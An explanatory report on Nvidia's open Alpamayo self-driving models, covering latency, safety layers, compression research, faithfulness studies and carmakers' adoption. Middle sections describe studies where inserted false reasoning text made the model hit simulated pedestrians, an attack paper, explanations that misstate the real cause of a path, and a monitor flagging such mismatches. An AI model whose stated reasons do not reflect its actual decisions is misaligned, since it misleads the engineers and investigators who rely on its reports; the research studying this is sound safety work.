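凤凰网 reported that Nvidia designed the model to run at 10 hertz, or once every 100 milliseconds. That rate can be consistent with a delay of at least 160 milliseconds, because the rate is how often a new path arrives and the delay is how old the images are when a path is ready. If the computer starts processing new images before it finishes the previous path, it can deliver a path every 100 milliseconds even though each one takes 190.

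Nvidia hasn't confirmed that 2 Edge works this way, and the overlap would be difficult to achieve because both calculations would need the same memory and processor at once. Without the overlap, the model could produce only five or six paths a second. Just before a new path arrived, the car would be following one based on images 320 to 380 milliseconds old, compared with 260 to 290 milliseconds at 10 hertz. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 0.8 to 1.3 metres in the extra 60 to 90 milliseconds. The 10 hertz figure may also have been a design target that the released software doesn't yet meet.

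A carmaker also needs to know whether the reported delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds includes a written explanation. At one byte per parameter and the memory speed assumed earlier, each pass through the backbone takes about 9 milliseconds. Writing a 40-token explanation one token at a time would take about 360 milliseconds, more than the reported delay. If DFlash2 gets four tokens accepted per pass, the explanation would take about 90 milliseconds, which could fit within that delay. Skipping explanations on empty roads lowers the average delay but doesn't help at a complicated junction, so engineers should measure the delay with the longest explanations the model produces.

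### Industrial vehicles and robots

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced that it was extending 2 Edge beyond passenger cars, including to humanoid and four-legged robots. Two days later, Nvidia (2026) published a separate robotics version with the same basic design. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. Because a walking robot can't use a path made of a car's accelerations and curvatures, the model produces a series of positions and headings, which the robot's own controller then has to carry out.

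Nvidia reports that this version had the highest success rate on three indoor navigation tests, although it was the smallest model in the comparison. Nvidia also published instructions for fine-tuning the model on demonstrations by the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulated buildings. Fine-tuning increased the share of goals the robot reached in simulation.

Nvidia used the original driving model for off-road vehicles. It could navigate a simulated quarry without further training, and fine-tuning on 60 scenarios made its paths on mining terrain more accurate. Nvidia also combined the original with a version trained off-road, using a small network called a router to divide the work between them. The combination reduced off-road path error by 13.0% while "recovering 5.6% of on-road accuracy".

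The word "recovering" implies that off-road training had made the model worse on ordinary roads. Carmakers face the same risk when they fine-tune a model. Training on snow in Norway could weaken its driving in Madrid, and the engineers won't notice if they test it only in Norway.

### What remains for the carmaker

A compiled model still has to work with the rest of the car. Engineers must calibrate and synchronise the cameras, connect the navigation system and convert the model's planned path into steering and braking. They must also decide what the car does if a path arrives late or not at all. It could briefly follow the previous path, which extends more than six seconds ahead, but it would soon need a safe way to stop.

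Most carmakers will also want a conventional safety layer, a simpler program that checks each path and can override it. A basic check for a stationary obstacle is whether the distance to it, $d$, is enough to stop:

$$d>v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\tau$ the delay before it brakes and $b$ its deceleration. At 50 km/h and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a car with a safety layer that reacts in 50 milliseconds needs 16.8 metres to stop. If it waited 190 milliseconds for the model, it would need 18.7 metres. The safety layer can also use radar or lidar, which 2 Edge doesn't receive, so a mistake in the camera images won't necessarily affect both.

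Such a check doesn't test whether a path makes sense. If a road worker waves the car away from a closed lane and the model continues into it, the lane may still be free of obstacles, and the safety layer would approve the path until the car got close to something solid.

Nvidia offers its Halos system to help with validation. Its operating software builds on DriveOS, which is certified to the highest level of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for dangerous faults in electronics and software. The certificate covers the operating system but not the driving model that runs on it, and a neural network can choose a bad path even when it runs without any fault.

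ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles more directly. Nvidia says the models' reasoning can support the safety case this specification calls for. But the explanation a model gives for a path may not be the real cause, and 2 Edge produces no explanation when it classifies a scene as routine. A carmaker will need other records for those scenes, such as the camera images and the model's internal features.

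In October, Nvidia added Halos SAFE, which links simulation, tests on the real computer, road tests and monitoring of cars in use. The testing companies dSPACE and IVEX and the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland worked with Nvidia on the assessment process. Potter says its purpose is to build traceable safety evidence for regulators. Carmakers can use Halos SAFE to organise this evidence, but they still have to collect it and obtain approval where the law requires it.

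The amount of evidence needed can be very large. If failures occur at random, at an average rate of one every $N$ kilometres, the chance of driving $n$ kilometres without one is about $e^{-n/N}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than that, a company has to drive about $3N$ kilometres without a failure. For a rate of one serious failure per million kilometres, that is about 3 million kilometres. The software's own failure rate has to be lowest at Level 4, where no driver can catch its mistakes.

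Any change to the weights weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Nvidia's results for the original model no longer describe the carmaker's version after fine-tuning, and quantising it again can also change its behaviour. Nvidia requires no particular test, but in its documentation for 2 Super it calls for further testing, from single components up to the complete system, with data from the intended use. It also advises developers to make sure the model meets their industry's requirements.

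The licence provides no warranty, so a carmaker that wants Nvidia to share responsibility would have to negotiate that separately. The carmaker should also keep every version of the model it releases, along with the clips it used for fine-tuning and calibration. If a car crashes two years later, investigators will need the version that was driving it, and Nvidia won't have a copy.

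## What researchers have built and tested with Alpamayo

Berkeley DeepDrive is an industry consortium at the University of California, Berkeley, and the only university centre among the four organisations Nvidia named in January 2026. Member companies fund its research on computer vision and machine learning for cars. In 2018, well before Alpamayo, Berkeley researchers published BDD-X, a dataset that pairs driving videos with written reasons for what the driver did.

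The centre's codirector, Wei Zhan, called the release "transformative" in Nvidia's January announcement but did not name any projects. The most detailed studies of Alpamayo come from other groups, including the University of Virginia, Stanford, Uber and the Korean university KAIST. Nvidia employees wrote one of the studies below and co-wrote another, so not all of this research is independent.

### Smaller and faster versions

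Pruning removes parts of a trained model that contribute little. It is harder for Alpamayo than for an ordinary language model because the same backbone has to support both the text and the driving path. Kim and colleagues, at KAIST and the parts supplier LG Innotek, found that the two outputs depend on partly different units in the later layers, and used this to decide what to cut from Alpamayo 1.5.

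Their method attaches an imaginary volume control, $\alpha_u$, to each unit $u$ and measures how much the model's error would change if someone turned it down slightly. Averaged over $N$ driving clips, the unit's importance is:

$$I(u)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial L_c}{\partial \alpha_u}\right|$$

Here $L_c$ is the error on clip $c$. The researchers calculate this once with the error in the text and once with the error in the path, using 100 clips. They then rank the units of each layer both ways, with 1 for the least important, and keep the higher of the two ranks:

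$$R(u)=\max\left(\text{rank}_{\text{text}}(u),\ \text{rank}_{\text{path}}(u)\right)$$

A unit that ranks 20th out of 1,000 for text but 900th for the path scores 900 and stays. Only units that matter little to both outputs score low.

With 24% of its parameters removed, the pruned model drove about as well as models pruned by the best rival methods, and it kept 94% of its original score on LingoQA, a test of questions about driving videos. With 30% removed, it was the only pruned model whose reasoning didn't collapse. The action expert was far larger than it needed to be. A tenth of the channels in its feed-forward layers accounted for about 98% of the channels' total measured importance, and removing nearly 94% of the channels hardly changed the path errors. This brought the total parameter reduction to 39.4%, cut peak memory by 36.6% and made the model 1.37 times as fast, without retraining.

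That speed-up is modest for a car. *FlashDrive* (2026) achieves a much larger one by reusing earlier calculations and drafting several tokens at a time, which cuts the time Alpamayo 1 needs for one path from 704 to 155 milliseconds. The average error of a single path fell from 1.87 to 1.66 metres, but the error of the best of six paths rose from 0.80 to 0.91 metres. The faster version probably produces less varied paths, which are more accurate on average but cover fewer possibilities. This trade-off may be worthwhile because a car follows only one path at a time. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) addresses the same problem by generating paths more efficiently.

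### Comparisons, attacks and a borrowed method

Other researchers compare their own models with Alpamayo. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), which presents a driving model called GroundAct, tests Alpamayo 1, 1.5 and 2 Super on 4,000 ordinary samples, 290 unusual ones and 512 high-risk ones. The researchers rebuilt three other methods on GroundAct's backbone and trained them on the same 140,500 samples as GroundAct, but they used Alpamayo as Nvidia released it. The comparison with Alpamayo can therefore show which finished model predicts better paths on the test samples, but not which design is better.

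*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) shows that Alpamayo 1.5 can produce many paths for one scene, but the released version gives no score for choosing among them, so anyone who builds a product on it will need another way to pick one. The researchers drew 16 paths per frame to measure variety and used the first to measure accuracy and collisions. They also gave the model images from only one front camera instead of its usual four, so their results probably understate its ability.

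*ReasonBreak* (2026) looks for ways to attack Alpamayo, on the grounds that even minor disturbances to a driving model can have severe consequences. Open weights make it easier for both researchers and attackers to find such attacks.

Some papers use Nvidia's ideas without using its model. *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the Chain-of-Causation labelling method to roadworks, where cones and barriers override the painted lanes. The researchers, from Peking University and the carmaker Xiaomi, trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that was apparently not an Alpamayo model. They argue that general models can usually detect the cones but still cite familiar things, such as traffic lights, to explain their driving.

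To correct this, they first run separate vision programs that list each object, its rough distance and whether it lies in the car's way. A language model must use this list when it writes the label. It chooses a decision from 28 options, names the causes without seeing later frames, and joins the two into one sentence. A second check discards labels that score below 8 out of 10. Only the labelling uses the vision programs, and the trained model works from camera frames and the car's recent path.

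On ROADWork, a public collection of 4,375 roadworks videos from 18 cities, training on these labels reduced the average path error by 9%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only agreement between the stated steering decision and the path reduced it by a further 3%. The result is useful to anyone who wants to apply Nvidia's labelling method to a narrow problem, but it isn't a measure of how well Alpamayo handles roadworks.

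### Whether the reasons cause the driving

The action expert also receives information from the images, so an explanation can match the path without having caused it. If a pedestrian steps into the road and the car stops, the pedestrian could have caused both the stop and the explanation. Collecting more scenes like this doesn't show whether the explanation caused the path.

A proper test changes the text and holds everything else fixed. If $x$ stands for the images and the car's motion, $y$ for the text and $a$ for the path, the experimenter compares:

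$$p(a \mid x, \text{do}(y=y_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad p(a \mid x, \text{do}(y=y_2))$$

The "do" marks text that the experimenter inserted rather than text the model generated after processing the images. If the two distributions are identical, the text has no effect in that scene.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at the path. Nvidia's evidence that reasoning lowers path error concerns whether the reasoning is functional, but a carmaker that wants to use explanations in a crash investigation needs them to be faithful.

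### Swapping the text

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber AV Labs ran the most thorough test of this kind in *VLADriveBench*. They replaced the model's explanation at each step with one of their own and left the images unchanged. As a control, they took out the model's own text and put it back. This didn't change the predicted paths in any of 24 experiments, so the replacement procedure itself didn't disturb the model.

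The table gives their results for Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty city street, averaged over seven runs. The first results column shows the change in how far ahead the model planned to be after two seconds, and the second shows the change in how far the car had travelled after 5.9 seconds in simulation.

| Inserted text | Planned distance | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.00 m | −0.6 m |
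| Accelerate | +0.08 m | +0.2 m |
| Brake for a pedestrian | −0.35 m | −14.9 m |
| Brake for a car | −0.39 m | −20.1 m |

The first two changes in distance driven are within the margin of error, and the last two are far outside it. Text about a nonexistent obstacle made the car slow sharply. Text about accelerating lengthened the planned path slightly but had no clear effect on the drive, perhaps because the car was already moving at a reasonable speed on an empty road.

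The researchers then put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car always stopped when it used its own text, but with the false text it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the false text had no effect. The false text seems to override the images when the obstacle is small in them, but not when the obstacle dominates them.

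Tests of a second model, ORION, show why the researchers had to intervene rather than only compare the text with the driving. ORION's text and driving agreed more closely than Alpamayo's in most scenes, but its path responded to the text regardless of meaning. Shuffling the words of an explanation that made it brake left the effect unchanged, and repeating the word "depicts" made it brake almost twice as hard.

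These experiments probably exaggerate the text's influence on Alpamayo. Nguyen and colleagues used CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated streets, because licensing restrictions kept them from testing on data like Alpamayo's own. The unfamiliar images probably weaken the model's vision, so the text influences it more. The researchers therefore treat the effect sizes as upper bounds, but expect the effects to go in the same direction elsewhere.

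*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for the same model. The researchers replaced the model's text with explanations that called for conflicting manoeuvres, and the path didn't change. But they tested only one scene, and they present it only as proof that such cases exist. The scene came from nuScenes, a set of real recordings from Boston and Singapore, so its images were closer to those Alpamayo trained on.

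The images' strong influence on the path might explain only part of the difference. The path also stayed the same when the researchers masked some of the model's inputs, apparently including the images, which should have made the text matter more. The car's recent motion may have been enough to determine the path in that scene. Nguyen and colleagues' result deserves more weight because it covers several routes and hundreds of steps, but it still needs to be tested on real recordings.

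In *Lost in Fog*, Nvidia researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) limited Alpamayo 1's explanations to a single token and compared its paths with those from normal runs. With full explanations, the path error was 11.8% lower on average. This suggests that the reasoning helps, but it doesn't show that the content of the text matters. The model had learned to produce a path after a complete explanation, so cutting the explanation off may simply have put it in an unfamiliar state. The researchers suggest a control with meaningless text of the same length.

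### Changing the images

The other approach alters the camera images instead of the text, then checks whether the text and path change together. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise or fog to images from 1,996 recorded scenes, or made them darker or brighter, for 15,968 comparisons in all.

| Change to the images | Explanations that changed | Increase in path error |
|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 18.1% | 0.01 m |
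| Light fog | 16.9% | 0.06 m |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 0.09 m |
| Much darker | 39.0% | 0.05 m |
| Severe noise | 52.7% | 0.30 m |

The error on clean images was 2.00 metres, so even severe noise increased the average error by only 15%. The paths moved more than that suggests, since a path can shift a long way without ending up further from the human's. On average, the path moved 21.8 metres when the explanation changed, 5.3 times as far as the 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These numbers appear to measure the difference between two whole paths of 64 points. Dividing them by $\sqrt{64}$ gives a typical gap at each point of about 2.7 metres when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't.

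Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a changed explanation is a good warning of an unreliable path. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the explanation changed the path, since the noise could have affected both. The path could also have changed because of how the model uses random numbers. The researchers reset these before each run, but the model uses them first to choose words and then to start its path. If both steps draw on the same sequence, an explanation of a different length would give the path different starting noise, and the path would change even if the action expert ignored the text.

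The method treats an explanation as changed if even one word differs, so many of the changed explanations may have kept the same meaning. A car also has no clean copy of a foggy image to compare with, so a warning system would have to look for changes between successive frames, or add a little noise and run the model twice.

Foutter and colleagues made more meaningful changes to the images. They used Gemini, Google's general AI model, to add hazards to 66 scenes from Germany, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. A faithful model should mention the hazard and change its path because of it. Alpamayo 1.5 responded appropriately in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its path in 15.4%, but it did both, for the right reason, in only 4.6%.

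Those percentages match 11, 10 and 3 scenes out of 65. If text and path had responded independently, they would have coincided in one or two scenes by chance, so three is little evidence of a connection. In one case, the model wrote that it should yield to the cyclist, but its path steered without slowing down. The painted images may have confused the model, and Gemini also did the grading. The researchers regard the scores as a rough indication of robustness, not a measure of driving ability.

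In May 2026, a similar study by He, Lu and colleagues, *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed, blurred and rearranged the visual input of Impromptu-VLA, a driving model with 3 billion parameters. Some of these changes had little effect on the model's behaviour, while others seriously affected safety. The paper cites Alpamayo but does not test it. The results are a reason to run the same test on Alpamayo, whose action expert also receives the car's recent motion and could rely on it too heavily.

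### Whether the reasons are correct and match the path

An explanation that influences the path helps only if it is true. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in Nvidia's simulator and judged them by hand. They counted an explanation as reliable if the scene supported it, the manoeuvre was safe and the logic was coherent.

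A third of the explanations failed, mostly because they described something that wasn't there. One gave a vehicle ahead as the reason for keeping a distance, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Explanations for following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but those for lane changes in only 16 of 42. Alpamayo 1.5 has no rear view by default, which may partly explain the lower reliability for lane changes.

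Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that did not match. That left 74 of the original 150 pairs with both a reliable explanation and a matching path. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so this share would probably be higher on an ordinary drive.

Of the 26 mismatched paths, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that compares the two outputs and raises an alarm when they disagree. Its main difficulty is with bends. If the road curves right and the car moves left within its lane, the car's path still ends up to the right of where it was pointing, so the monitor can raise a false alarm. Giving the monitor the car's position relative to the lane, taken from a detailed map, removed many of these false alarms.

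With Claude Opus 5.5, a general model from Anthropic, as the judge, the best version of the monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs. It was much less precise as a safety alarm, flagging 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones, so most alarms would have been false. The researchers had also removed the unreliable explanations by hand before this test, which can't be done while a car is driving. The monitor looks more useful for searching through simulated drives than for deciding when to brake.

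Chembu and colleagues tested causal understanding with a benchmark of 7,285 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about which parts of a traffic scene affect a car's actions or could soon do so. In their example, a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a vehicle parked at the roadside. The light is the reason the car proceeds, the pedestrian could soon become a reason to stop, and the parked vehicle is irrelevant.

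Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model that Nvidia used as Alpamayo's backbone, scored 70.6%, the best result of the 13 models. Alpamayo did better on things that affected the car (46.4%) than on irrelevant ones (32.7%), so it may tend to treat whatever is visible as a cause.

A score below chance usually has some cause besides ignorance. The benchmark marks an answer wrong if the software can't find a clear yes, no or letter in it, and a model trained to explain its own driving may answer such questions badly even if it handles the scene well. Alpamayo's paths were much better than its answers. They ranked fourth of 13 in ordinary scenes, and second when the question described a change to the scene that the model had to plan for. Across all 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no relation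 between good answers and good paths, so a developer can't test one as a substitute for the other.

### Consistency training as Nvidia's reply

Nvidia anticipated part of this criticism by using reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the model's text and its planned path. It released Alpamayo 1 without this training and Alpamayo 1.5 with it, so outsiders can compare the two.

Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text had three to five times as much effect on the path in Alpamayo 1.5 as in Alpamayo 1, and they credit reinforcement learning for the difference. This is the best outside support for Nvidia's approach, but it isn't conclusive. They also say 1.5 has a stronger backbone and more training data, either of which could have made the path depend more on the text.

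Foutter and colleagues made a closer comparison of Alpamayo versions from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged the explanations for 200 samples, and the researchers compared the path errors. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that much of the improvement in driving doesn't come from better explanations. One of the senior researchers, Marco Pavone, directs Nvidia's research on automated vehicles, so a rival's bias can't explain the result.

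Many mismatches also remain after reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues found a 26% mismatch rate in Alpamayo 1.5, which had already undergone that training. Nvidia's own consistency score implies a rate of roughly 15%. The two figures are compatible, given that Yu and colleagues chose varied scenes and used human judgment instead of simple rules.

A more basic problem is that the text and the path can agree without the text influencing the path, as happened in ORION. Rewarding agreement may train the model to produce a path that follows the text, or to write text that predicts the path the action expert would have produced anyway. Chembu and colleagues go further and argue that such rewards damage causal understanding. Alpamayo lost the most relative to its backbone, 33.7 percentage points, while a model whose training rewarded correct answers lost 2.3. With only four pairs of model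 and backbone, many other differences in training could explain the pattern.

Foutter and colleagues propose rewarding a planner when each step follows from the one before, from the scene to its description, then to the reason, and so on to the path. They trained a critic called Pinocchio to check these steps and used it to train their own planner. On about 20,000 German scenes, every step followed from the one before in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths, but their planner's path error was about 4% higher. In the scenes with the painted hazards, their planner responded correctly in 5 of 66, two more than Alpamayo. They describe this as 1.6 times Alpamayo's rate.

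Closer coupling between the text and the car's path isn't always safer, either, because a false reason can stop the car or, worse, keep it moving. On a simulated suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 produced explanations about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, and it got stuck in all four runs. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text telling it to accelerate, it finished every time.

The text in Alpamayo 1.5 is probably one of several influences on the car's path, strong when the images are unclear or unfamiliar and weak when an obstacle fills the view. An engineer has to measure how much the text matters in a particular scene. Because the model's weights are open, an engineer could rerun the scene after a crash with altered text and see whether the path changes.

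### The two public competitions

Nvidia runs two competitions on Hugging Face. The AlpaSim End-to-End Closed-Loop Challenge 2026 ranks models by how well they drive in the simulator. Nvidia corrected the scoring in October 2026, so earlier rankings may no longer hold.

The Physical AI AV Reasoning (OOD) Challenge 2026 ranks models by their written reasoning in unusual scenes. "OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. According to Nvidia's fact page, teams can train on 1,450 labelled clips and check their progress on another 290, while Nvidia withholds the labels for the final test. This prevents teams from training directly on the answers.

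A team could win the reasoning competition with explanations that have no effect on its model's path, so a good result there wouldn't show that the model is faithful. On a similar Nvidia benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored higher than any Alpamayo model without having to drive. In the closed-loop competition, a model can drive well without explaining anything. A third ranking could measure how far a model's path responds to changed reasons, which neither competition does, and Nguyen and colleagues have published a method for this.

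### What the downloads show

Nvidia reports on its fact page more than 600,000 downloads from Hugging Face as of August 2026. That is a large number for a specialised model that needs a powerful graphics card, and it shows interest well beyond the four organisations in the January announcement.

The number of downloads on Hugging Face doesn't show how many people or companies use the Alpamayo models. The site counts requests for a model's files, so one laboratory that starts the model on 50 rented machines can add 50 to the total, and an automated nightly test adds more. The total also includes people who tried the model once and deleted it. The total can also understate use, since a company may download the weights once and copy them to hundreds of its own computers.

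The fact page lists "Alpamayo download counts show production adoption" among common wrong claims. It cites Pavone's warning against describing downloads or experiments as confirmed production deployment. The warning is sensible, and it carries some weight because Nvidia would benefit if people believed otherwise.

There are fewer research papers, but they are better evidence of use because they record which model people ran and what they did with it. Yu and colleagues call the Alpamayo family the common testbed for work on whether driving explanations are faithful. They chose it partly because the open weights and simulator let others reproduce every result. Most of these researchers examined Alpamayo, compressed it or compared it with their own work. Their papers show that it has become a standard research model, but they don't show that cars are being built on it.

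## JLR, Lucid and Uber since their January 2026 statements

JLR, Lucid and Uber are the three companies from Nvidia's January 2026 announcement that could put Alpamayo into vehicles. As of early December, none appears to have announced that it is building a car or service with the open models. All three have made firmer commitments to other Nvidia products, and those commitments are easy to mistake for adoption of the models.

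### A ladder of commitment

A company's commitment to a technology can be ranked at four levels. The lowest is interest, where an executive praises the technology or says the company is looking into it. The next is development, where the company's engineers or researchers work with it, for example to label recordings or train a smaller model. The third is a programme, which is an agreement or public plan to use it in particular vehicles or places. The highest is the road, where vehicles that depend on it drive on public streets, in tests or with customers.

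A company can be at different levels for different Nvidia products. The table gives the highest level that public evidence supports as of early December 2026.

| Company | Open Alpamayo models | Nvidia's full driving software | Nvidia's in-vehicle computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLR | Interest | Programme | Programme |
| Lucid | Interest | Programme | Road (tests) |
| Uber | Development (research only) | Programme | Road (tests) |

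Actual use of the open models could be higher than public evidence suggests, because carmakers rarely disclose the tools they use in development. In March, Nvidia (2026) said that more than 100,000 automotive developers had downloaded Alpamayo, but it didn't say who employed them, and the figure may be for downloads rather than people. It would be a little surprising if nobody at JLR or Lucid had tried a model. But the models are free, so trying one wouldn't show much about what either company plans to sell.

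Press coverage has sometimes overstated the companies' use of Alpamayo. Flaherty wrote in *Open-source AI model and tools for driverless cars* that JLR and Lucid "are using the Alpamayo 1 model for deployment" of Level 4 systems, but Nvidia had said only that they were showing interest. The licence at the time also ruled out commercial deployment without a separate agreement.

### JLR

JLR's partnership with Nvidia began nearly four years before the Alpamayo release. In February 2022, Jaguar Land Rover (2022), as the company then called itself, announced that it would build all its new vehicles on Nvidia's DRIVE platform from 2025. The agreement covered Nvidia's Orin computer, its DRIVE AV driving software, and AI features for the cabin, such as driver monitoring. JLR also planned to train AI models on Nvidia machines in its own data centres and to test its software in Nvidia's simulator.

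JLR was already a customer for a complete Nvidia driving system when it praised Alpamayo in Nvidia's press release, so it had a reason to be friendly and less reason to build its own driving software from an open model. But the two companies had agreed to develop the system jointly, and JLR's engineers could use Alpamayo in that work.

The start date has since slipped by a year. On an undated but evidently later partner page, Nvidia says all new Range Rover, Defender, Discovery and Jaguar vehicles will use its platform "starting in 2026". Nvidia doesn't explain the change, but delays to JLR's electric cars probably contributed. If "all new vehicles" means newly designed models, the promise can't take effect until JLR has a new model to sell. Autocar reported in *Range Rover Electric pushed back to 2026* that JLR had postponed the start of orders for the car from late 2025, to allow more time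 for testing and for demand to pick up. Autocar thought the delay could also affect an electric Range Rover Velar and the first of the new Jaguars.

Nvidia still lists Orin as the computer for JLR's cars. It intends the smaller models distilled from Alpamayo to run on the newer DRIVE AGX Thor, so JLR's next cars seem poorly suited to running one. JLR could still use the large teacher models in its data centres to label recordings or check another model's driving, since neither task depends on the computer in the car.

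In JLR's January statement, quoted by Nvidia, Thomas Müller, then the company's executive director of product engineering, said that open-sourcing models like Alpamayo gives "developers and researchers new tools to tackle complex real-world scenarios safely". He didn't say whether those developers included JLR's own. Müller has since become chief technology officer, but his appointment isn't evidence that JLR has decided to use Alpamayo.

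In June 2026, JLR (2026) presented its strategy to investors and did not mention Nvidia, Alpamayo or automated driving in the press release. The presentation mainly covered offering more hybrids, growing in North America and cutting costs by £1.7 billion, so the omission is only weak evidence about JLR's plans for automated driving. JLR also reaffirmed that it will invest £18 billion over five years in technology, vehicle platforms and the transformation of the business, and some of that money could easily go to automated driving. Still, a company close to selling a Level 4 car would probably have told its investors.

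In July 2026, JLR previewed the Range Rover GT in *RANGE ROVER PREVIEWS FIFTH MEMBER OF THE FAMILY* (2026) as the first electric Range Rover on a new platform. The delayed Range Rover Electric followed at the start of September, as Leggett (2026) reported in *JLR's Range Rover brand adds an all-electric model for first time*. On 7 October, JLR revealed the Jaguar Type 01, an electric four-door grand tourer.

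According to McKimm, in *2027 Jaguar Type 01 Officially Debuts as 1,015 HP Half-Price Rolls-Royce*, an Nvidia-powered controller runs the cockpit of JLR's Type 01. McKimm doesn't identify the supplier of the driver-assistance computer. It may well be Nvidia too, given the 2022 agreement, but using Nvidia only for the cockpit would not fulfil JLR's promise to build the car on Nvidia's driving platform.

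The car has ten external cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors for driver assistance. McKimm lists no lidar, which Lucid and Nvidia include in their plan for a Level 4 car. The driver will therefore most likely have to supervise the Type 01, at least at launch. TechSpot's *Jaguar's Type 01 brings its bold concept design* puts the first deliveries in the second half of 2027, about two years after the date JLR originally set for its Nvidia-based cars.

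### Lucid

Lucid made its main agreement with Nvidia in October 2025, a little over two months before the Alpamayo announcement. Lucid (2025) said it intended to sell one of the first Level 4 cars that private customers could own. It planned to do this with its forthcoming midsize cars, which would carry two DRIVE AGX Thor computers, use cameras, radar and lidar, and run Nvidia's DRIVE AV driving software. Nobody in the car supervises the driving at Level 4, so a second computer is useful for stopping the car safely if the first one fails.

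Lucid planned to begin with what it calls Level 2++, on both the midsize cars and its existing Gravity SUV. The label, which isn't an official SAE level, describes a system that can handle a whole trip while the driver keeps watching the road. Until then, Lucid had relied on DreamDrive Pro, a driver-assistance system it developed itself and introduced in 2021. The company gave no date for the Level 4 version.

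Lambert reports that Lucid has delayed the first of its midsize cars, the Cosmos, to 2027. (The car is unrelated to Nvidia's Cosmos models.) Lucid intended to start these cars at Level 2++, so customers will presumably wait even longer for one they don't need to supervise.

Kai Stepper (Lucid spells it "Kay") was Lucid's vice president for driver assistance and autonomous driving when Nvidia announced Alpamayo. In Nvidia's press release, Stepper called simulation, datasets and reasoning models "important elements of the evolution" towards physical AI, but mentioned no plan to use Alpamayo. Stepper was much more specific in a press release the same day about Lucid's robotaxi for Uber, saying the project combined Lucid's vehicle, Nuro's technology and Uber's scale.

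In March, Lucid and nine other organisations joined Nvidia's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. The lab is part of Nvidia's safety work, so joining it strengthens Lucid's ties with Nvidia but does not show that Lucid uses the open models. Five months later, Nvidia's fact page listed as a common error the claim that Lucid is an Alpamayo customer, and explained that Lucid had chosen Hyperion.

Lucid's cars may still end up with something derived from Alpamayo. Nvidia's full driving software includes a reasoning model, which could come with the software if Lucid buys it for its midsize cars. Nvidia's engineers would have done the fine-tuning and distillation, so Lucid would not need to download the open models. A production car would then be using Nvidia's research, but other carmakers would learn little about how practical it is to build on the open models themselves.

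Lucid's robotaxi customers have chosen the driving software for their vehicles. Uber's Lucid vehicles use Nuro's software. Bolt, which ordered at least 25,000 Lucid vehicles for Europe, picked the Alpamayo Stack in October. Stepper, by then president of Lucid Technologies, spoke for Lucid on the Bolt project.

Lucid has good commercial reasons to accept either system. Kothari writes in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that the company has spent billions, has struggled to increase its car sales and is turning increasingly to robotaxis. A carmaker in that position would gain more from a vehicle that works with whatever software a fleet operator prefers than from paying to turn Alpamayo into its own robotaxi driver.

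### The Gravity robotaxi

Lucid, Uber and the self-driving company Nuro are developing a robotaxi, which has made the most progress of any project involving the three companies. It is a Lucid Gravity with extra sensors, and passengers will book it through Uber. As of early December 2026, the service has not opened to the public.

| Date | Step | In the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The first test cars arrive | A human driver |
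| December 2025 | Nuro begins autonomous tests on public roads | A human supervisor |
| April 2026 | Uber employees begin taking rides | A human supervisor |
| November 2026 | Nuro begins driverless tests | Nobody |
| First quarter of 2027 (planned) | The public service opens | Nobody |

The partners originally hoped to open the service in 2026. Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) reported that target in October 2025, and Lucid (2026) repeated it when the partners unveiled the vehicle in January. GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026) reports that they announced the driverless tests on 24 November and now expect to open in early 2027, with Uber employees riding first. A delay of a few months is small for a project of this kind, and the partners have begun the most difficult step before launch, which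 is removing the supervisor.

The tests are still limited. Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, lists four test cities south of San Francisco: Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Nuro had first tested the cars without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas, where the tests included encounters with pedestrians and with vehicles that ignored the right of way. Electrek reported that Nuro's permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, granted in May, allows driverless tests in two counties, day and night, at up to 45 miles (72 kilometres) an hour. That speed limit effectively rules out motorways.

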